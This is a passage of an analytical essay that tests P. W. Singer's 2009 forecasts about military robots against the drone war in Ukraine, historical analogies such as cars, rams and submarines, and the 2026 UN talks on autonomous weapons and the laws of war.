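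AEI's essay also finds that Spain was "of limited value in forecasting" the next war, because both sides were weak and received only small numbers of early weapons. The essay argues that this is a reason to take Ukraine more seriously, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to discount Ukraine. Unlike Spain's two sides, Russia and Ukraine are strong states with large arms industries. A war between the United States and China would open with stealth aircraft and advanced missiles, but both countries might soon run short of them and have to fight with the kind of weapons now in use in Ukraine. This is a reasonable guess, though it assumes a long war.

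### Crude weapons that stayed crude

Whether the robots' crudeness in 2009 was a promising sign depends on how many crude weapons failed. If nine out of ten weapons that later changed war began as crude machines, and nine out of ten failures did too, then a new weapon's crudeness would not help predict whether it will succeed.

Failures are easy to find. The United States spent 16 years and about $5 billion on a Boeing 747 with a laser for shooting down missiles, and cancelled it in 2011. An older case is a bigger problem for Singer, whose best evidence was that soldiers wanted robots. At the Battle of Lissa in 1866, an Austrian warship sank an Italian one by ramming it. Navies then built rams into their ships for about forty years, and the rams probably sank more friendly ships by accident than enemy ships in battle. Navies wanted rams, and ramming had worked in combat, but it had no lasting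 effect on naval warfare.

In 2009, price was a better clue to how robots would change war. Singer mentioned a hobbyist's $1,000 drone to show that robots would be hard to control, not that they would become cheap enough to throw away. The drones later used in large numbers at the front in Ukraine descend far more from hobby drones like that one than from the Predator.

### An illustration with dates

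Singer never matched years one to one, but doing so helps test how well his comparisons hold. If 2009 corresponds to 1908, then 2026 corresponds to 1925, when Americans had about a hundred times as many motor vehicles as in 1908. The United States had roughly 17,000 military robots at the end of 2008, so the same growth would give about 1.7 million, a number that Russia and Ukraine each exceed in a single year.

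The counts of cars and robots are not directly comparable, though robots seem to have outpaced cars. Most attack drones fly only once, while a car lasted for years, so counting drones is closer to counting artillery shells. The car figures also cover one country's stock, while the robot figures cover what two other countries use up. American car registrations rose every year from 1908 to 1925, whereas military robots spread unevenly until 2022 and then rose sharply because of a war.

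The starting year is also debatable. The closest equivalent to the Model T may be the Phantom, a ready-to-fly quadcopter that the Chinese firm DJI began selling in 2013 for under $700. If 2013 corresponds to 1908, when the Model T went on sale, then 2026 corresponds to 1921.

If 2009 corresponds to 1918 instead, then 2026 corresponds to 1935, the year Germany formed its first panzer divisions. On this schedule robots are well ahead of tanks, which had not dominated any war by 1935, while drones now cause most of the Russian casualties in Europe's largest war since 1945. But robots have not produced a breakthrough like the one German tanks made in France in May 1940. Because drones can easily find and hit troops who gather for an attack, they have helped to keep the front in Ukraine nearly still, much as machine guns did on the Western Front in 1915.

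### Motherships, swarms and the American lead

Armies have built motherships, but mostly to carry robots. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at air bases, in an operation called Spider's Web. In July 2026 an uncrewed Ukrainian boat delivered a ground robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. Bidochko describes this as probably the first mission of its kind. Singer's mothership was also a command post, but fighting from one has not become normal. Ukrainian and Russian drone crews work from many scattered shelters, and a pilot usually flies one drone at a time.

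Swarms have made less progress. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, unlike the hundreds launched together in mass attacks that journalists often call swarms. Such coordination was still on a small scale in 2025, when Ukrainian units were using software from a firm called Swarmer that let about three drones set the timing of their strikes among themselves.

Armies instead developed something closer to the blend that Singer had guessed at. AEI's essay describes drones, artillery, rockets and jamming working as a single system, in which crews see targets that thousands of other people and machines have found. This is a form of combined arms in which shared information matters as much as any one machine.

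The United States owned most of the world's best-known military robots in 2009, but its early lead in small drones did not last. In July 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wrote in a memo that American units lacked the small, lethal drones that modern fighting required. That December the American command for the Middle East announced a squadron of cheap attack drones modelled on the Iranian Shahed, which Russia had been firing at Ukraine for three years.

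Singer was therefore right that the first owner would lose its lead. It is less clear that doctrine has decided who gained. Ukraine has organised for robots more thoroughly than anyone, with a separate military branch and a market where units spend the points they earn. But Russia has adapted too, and fielded fibre-optic drones early. According to AEI's essay, a change in jamming or drone software can spread across the front within weeks, so neither side has much time to benefit from a better idea. The German army needed its advantage for only six weeks in 1940, whereas neither Russia nor Ukraine has held one long enough to win in almost five years of war.

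## What the comparisons implied about autonomous weapons and the law

Singer also claimed that human control over robots would decrease and that law would lag behind their use. His main evidence for the first claim was automatic air defences, which the American military already had in 2009.

### How people leave the loop

American officers of the time often promised that there would always be a human in the loop, meaning that a person would approve each attack. Singer (2009) argued in *In the Loop?* that this was already untrue of some weapons. The Navy's Aegis system, which has defended ships against aircraft and missiles since the 1980s, has four modes. In the most cautious mode, sailors work with the computer to choose targets. In the least cautious, the computer does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. Sailors can override it in any mode, but Singer thought they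 rarely would.

Singer's starkest example was C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells fired at a base. He wrote in *Scientific American* that its operator had half a second to overrule it and that few were willing to try. An operator in that position can do little more than veto the machine's actions. Someone makes the important choices earlier, when programming the machine, which Singer told the Red Cross interviewers could be days, weeks or even years before the battle.

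Singer's longest example of people trusting a computer too much is weaker than he made it seem. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Singer wrote that the computer marked the plane as a fighter and that the crew trusted it over the evidence. But the Navy's inquiry mostly blamed the crew, finding that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing while sailors under stress reported that it was diving towards them. In Singer's other, stronger example, from 2003, Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet after misclassifying them as missiles, and a Pentagon review found that the army had trained the crews to trust the software.

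Singer expected several pressures to widen the robots' role. An army that wants to use fewer people needs each operator to supervise many robots. But operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled two drones at once, so the robots would have to do more by themselves. If a robot needs permission to fire, an enemy can disable it by cutting its radio link. A robot that automatically points a laser at a sniper could just as easily fire a bullet. Each exception to human control looks reasonable, and Singer argued that each would make the next easier to accept.

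For the near future, Singer expected mixed teams in which a human "quarterback" directs robots that have some freedom to react. The US Air Force is working on such teams, and prototypes of uncrewed jets meant to accompany a fighter pilot first flew in 2025. Mixed teams are still rare in Ukraine.

Armies have adopted autonomous weapons less readily than Singer feared. He cited a 2005 American military report suggesting that autonomous robots would be the norm in battle within 20 years, which did not happen. Automatic defences did spread. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) described armoured vehicles that shoot down a rocket-propelled grenade before the crew knows it is coming. But a grenade in flight is easy to recognise and carries no people, so trusting a machine to hit one does not commit an army to letting machines choose which people to kill.

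### Apples, tomatoes and the ethical governor

In the 2012 interview Singer said that AI could not effectively tell an apple from a tomato, which any two-year-old can do. The claim was badly out of date within months, and it was an exaggeration even when he made it, because in 1996 IBM researchers had demonstrated a supermarket scale that recognised fruit and vegetables by camera.

That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, researchers at the University of Toronto, won a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per picture. Theirs missed the right answer 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the best programs missed about 4 percent, slightly fewer than a person who had practised for the test. AI models can now describe a whole scene in a paragraph.

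Singer had raised a harder problem two years earlier. Software might detect a man with a rifle from a kilometre away, and even determine from the heat of the barrel whether he had just fired it, but identifying him as an insurgent, an allied militiaman or a shopkeeper would be as hard for the machine as for a soldier. Better machine vision helps only a little, since the answer often depends on facts that an image doesn't show.

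Singer was too dismissive of the "ethical governor", software that would stop a robot from breaking the laws of war. He called it vapourware and said that it "literally does not exist." But Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had published a prototype with two colleagues in 2009. It ran only in simulation, where it checked a drone's planned strikes against a list of rules and blocked any that broke one. In one test it blocked a strike on fighters gathered in a cemetery, but it could do so only because someone had already entered the cemetery's location.

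No army appears to have fielded a governor of this kind. Armies do use simpler related tools, such as lists of sites that crews may not strike and software that estimates how many civilians a bomb would kill.

Singer's better argument was that a working governor would not settle the difficult cases. He described a sniper in Somalia who fired with two women sitting in front of him and four children lying on top of him, and ambulances that carried ammunition along with the wounded. Lawyers could argue for hours about what the law requires in such cases, so a programmer has no agreed answer to code.

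### Who picks the target in 2026

People use the word "autonomous" for very different machines. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. It helps to ask who picks a weapon's target and who steers it.

With an ordinary attack drone in Ukraine, the pilot does both until impact. Remote control is also common in air defence, although Singer's argument suggests it should be rarest there. *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published in November 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, discusses Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret that can in theory find and shoot down drones by itself. Technicians and users told the author, Noah Sylvia, that this mode was immature and largely ineffective because they lacked good data to train it, so people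 aim the turrets remotely. Russia also keeps changing its drones, which makes them harder to train a system on than the shells that C-RAM shoots at.

Many newer drones steer themselves over the last stretch. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and flies the drone into it. This helps because the radio link often fails near the target, where jamming is strong and the drone is low. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A person still chooses the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense, but nobody can call off the attack if the link is lost.

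A few weapons pick their own targets. Since the 1990s, Israel has sold the Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. There is much less evidence of weapons choosing vehicles or people as targets. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that any had done so. In 2023 the Ukrainian firm Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had made such attacks on a small scale. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists likewise described a few uses in conflict zones but no wide rollout. Their account of limited use is probably close to the truth, because they want a ban and have reason to emphasize how widely the weapons are used.

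Sylvia finds more broadly that AI has mattered less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its systems and data. AI models need large amounts of reliable data, and Ukraine's forces are so decentralised that even routine information can be hard to gather in one place. He relies on his own observations and conversations rather than measurements, but this finding fits what happened with the turrets. It also means that bad data may do more than any rule to keep people in control. If so, human control could weaken quickly once the data improves.

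Singer's point about the radio link has held up best, because jamming has been a bigger reason than speed for letting machines carry out the last part of an attack. Jamming does not affect fibre-optic drones, so their pilots stay in control to the end. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, had mocked the cables on ground robots of the 1980s because any enemy with scissors could cut them.

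### Traffic laws before cars

Singer's remark that there were no traffic laws before the horseless carriage is wrong. In 1652 New Amsterdam, the Dutch town that became New York, banned driving wagons and carts at a gallop. Britain's Highway Act of 1835 required drivers to keep left and made "furious" driving an offence. In 1868 London put up a gas-lit traffic signal outside Parliament to control horse-drawn traffic.

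Britain regulated steam vehicles on its roads before cars arrived, and for a time those rules were much too strict for cars. An 1865 act limited steam vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not lift the worst of these limits for light motor vehicles until 1896.

A narrower version of Singer's point is sound. Cars led to driving licences, number plates and compulsory insurance, which few people had needed for a horse. Legislators kept the old rules that still worked and added new ones after seeing what cars did.

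### The submarine

Singer's main legal example was the submarine, which he discussed most fully with the Austrian defence ministry. In July 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle published "Danger!", a story in which a small country starves Britain by sinking merchant ships with submarines. By Singer's account, the Admiralty publicly mocked the idea on legal grounds, saying that any officer who did this would be shot by his own side. Germany soon used submarines this way, and the dispute over whether this was lawful helped bring the United States into the war.

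The outline is right, but the mockery came from naval men whom the *Strand Magazine*, which ran the story, had asked for comments, not from the Admiralty. One of them, a retired admiral, said the officer would be shot. Winston Churchill, the Admiralty's political head, did share the disbelief. When Admiral Fisher warned him of submarine attacks on merchant ships, he replied in January 1914 that no civilised power would ever make them. Singer later held Churchill up as the model for leaders facing new weapons.

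Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915. That May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. Germany limited its submarine attacks after American protests, then returned to sinking ships without warning in February 1917, and the United States declared war in April. Germany's secret offer of an alliance to Mexico also angered Americans, but the submarine attacks were the main cause of the declaration.

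The law already covered submarine attacks on merchant ships. Long-standing rules required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its only protection and risked being fired on, because Britain was arming merchant ships. Singer listed poison gas among weapons that armies used before anyone had agreed on rules, but Germany and its main European enemies had all accepted a ban on gas shells before the war. At Ypres in 1915 the Germans released gas from cylinders and argued that the ban did not cover cylinders.

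Governments tried again to limit submarine warfare after the First World War. A protocol signed in London in 1936 restated the old rules and applied them to submarines, and Germany joined that year. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning. Its captain had broken his orders, but within about a year Germany had dropped nearly all its limits around Britain. The United States, which had gone to war over the issue in 1917, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but did not base his sentence on it, partly because the British and Americans had done similar things.

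Libya in 2011 was a better example of law lagging behind technology, and Singer used it too. A 1973 American law requires a president to get Congress's approval within 60 days of sending forces into hostilities. According to Singer, the Obama administration said on the sixtieth day that it needed no approval because no Americans were at risk, and 146 drone strikes followed. The administration's full argument also relied on the mission's limited aims and the low chance of escalation. Still, Congress wrote the law assuming that a country at war puts its own people in danger, and drones had weakened that assumption.

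### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. In October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

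The deciding conference ended on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts. By half past three, the states had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, with no mention of prohibitions and no decision on whether it would be legally binding.

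American policy allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued its directive on them in November 2012, seven months after Singer complained to the Red Cross about the slow pace of law. It requires the weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2023 revision kept those words. Many new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the directive does not require a human in the loop.

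In June 2026 President Trump told the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is due to begin work by October 2027 and, despite its name, is meant to build and supply cheap unmanned systems in general, including remotely controlled ones.

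Hegseth took the name of the project to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command from Agincourt, where English longbows beat French knights in 1415. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, pointed out that France went on to win that war. Singer had used the same battle in a *Scientific American* passage on why the first owners of a new technology lose their lead.

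### For and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty want rules before the weapons become common. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving technology. The organisation has argued since 2012 that machines cannot read people's intentions as soldiers can, and that nobody may be answerable when one kills unlawfully, because the commander did not pick the target and the programmer could not foresee it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose staff once told Singer they had no time for robots, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and for restrictions on the rest.

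The United States would rather leave controls to each state under the existing laws of war. American diplomats have argued in Geneva that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate, and that a ban would prevent this benefit. In 2012 Singer gave an example that supports their argument, though he did not think robots would solve the ethics of war. A soldier bursting into a room has an instant to tell a rifle from a broom, while a robot can wait until somebody shoots at it. Russia also says that existing law is enough. Other sceptics add that inspectors could hardly check a ban, since a drone that follows a target chosen for it might need only a software update to choose its own.

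The failure of the submarine rules supports the sceptics. The rules failed because a submarine that obeyed them lost most of its value, and a total ban on machines choosing targets would likewise deprive armies of a defence against jamming. But in 1995 states used the same UN convention to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had made them a normal weapon. States gave up little, because other weapons could do most of what such lasers could. The Red Cross proposal falls between these cases. It would let armies use such machines against missiles and, under limits, against tanks and radars, but not against infantry, who now do most of the attacking in Ukraine.
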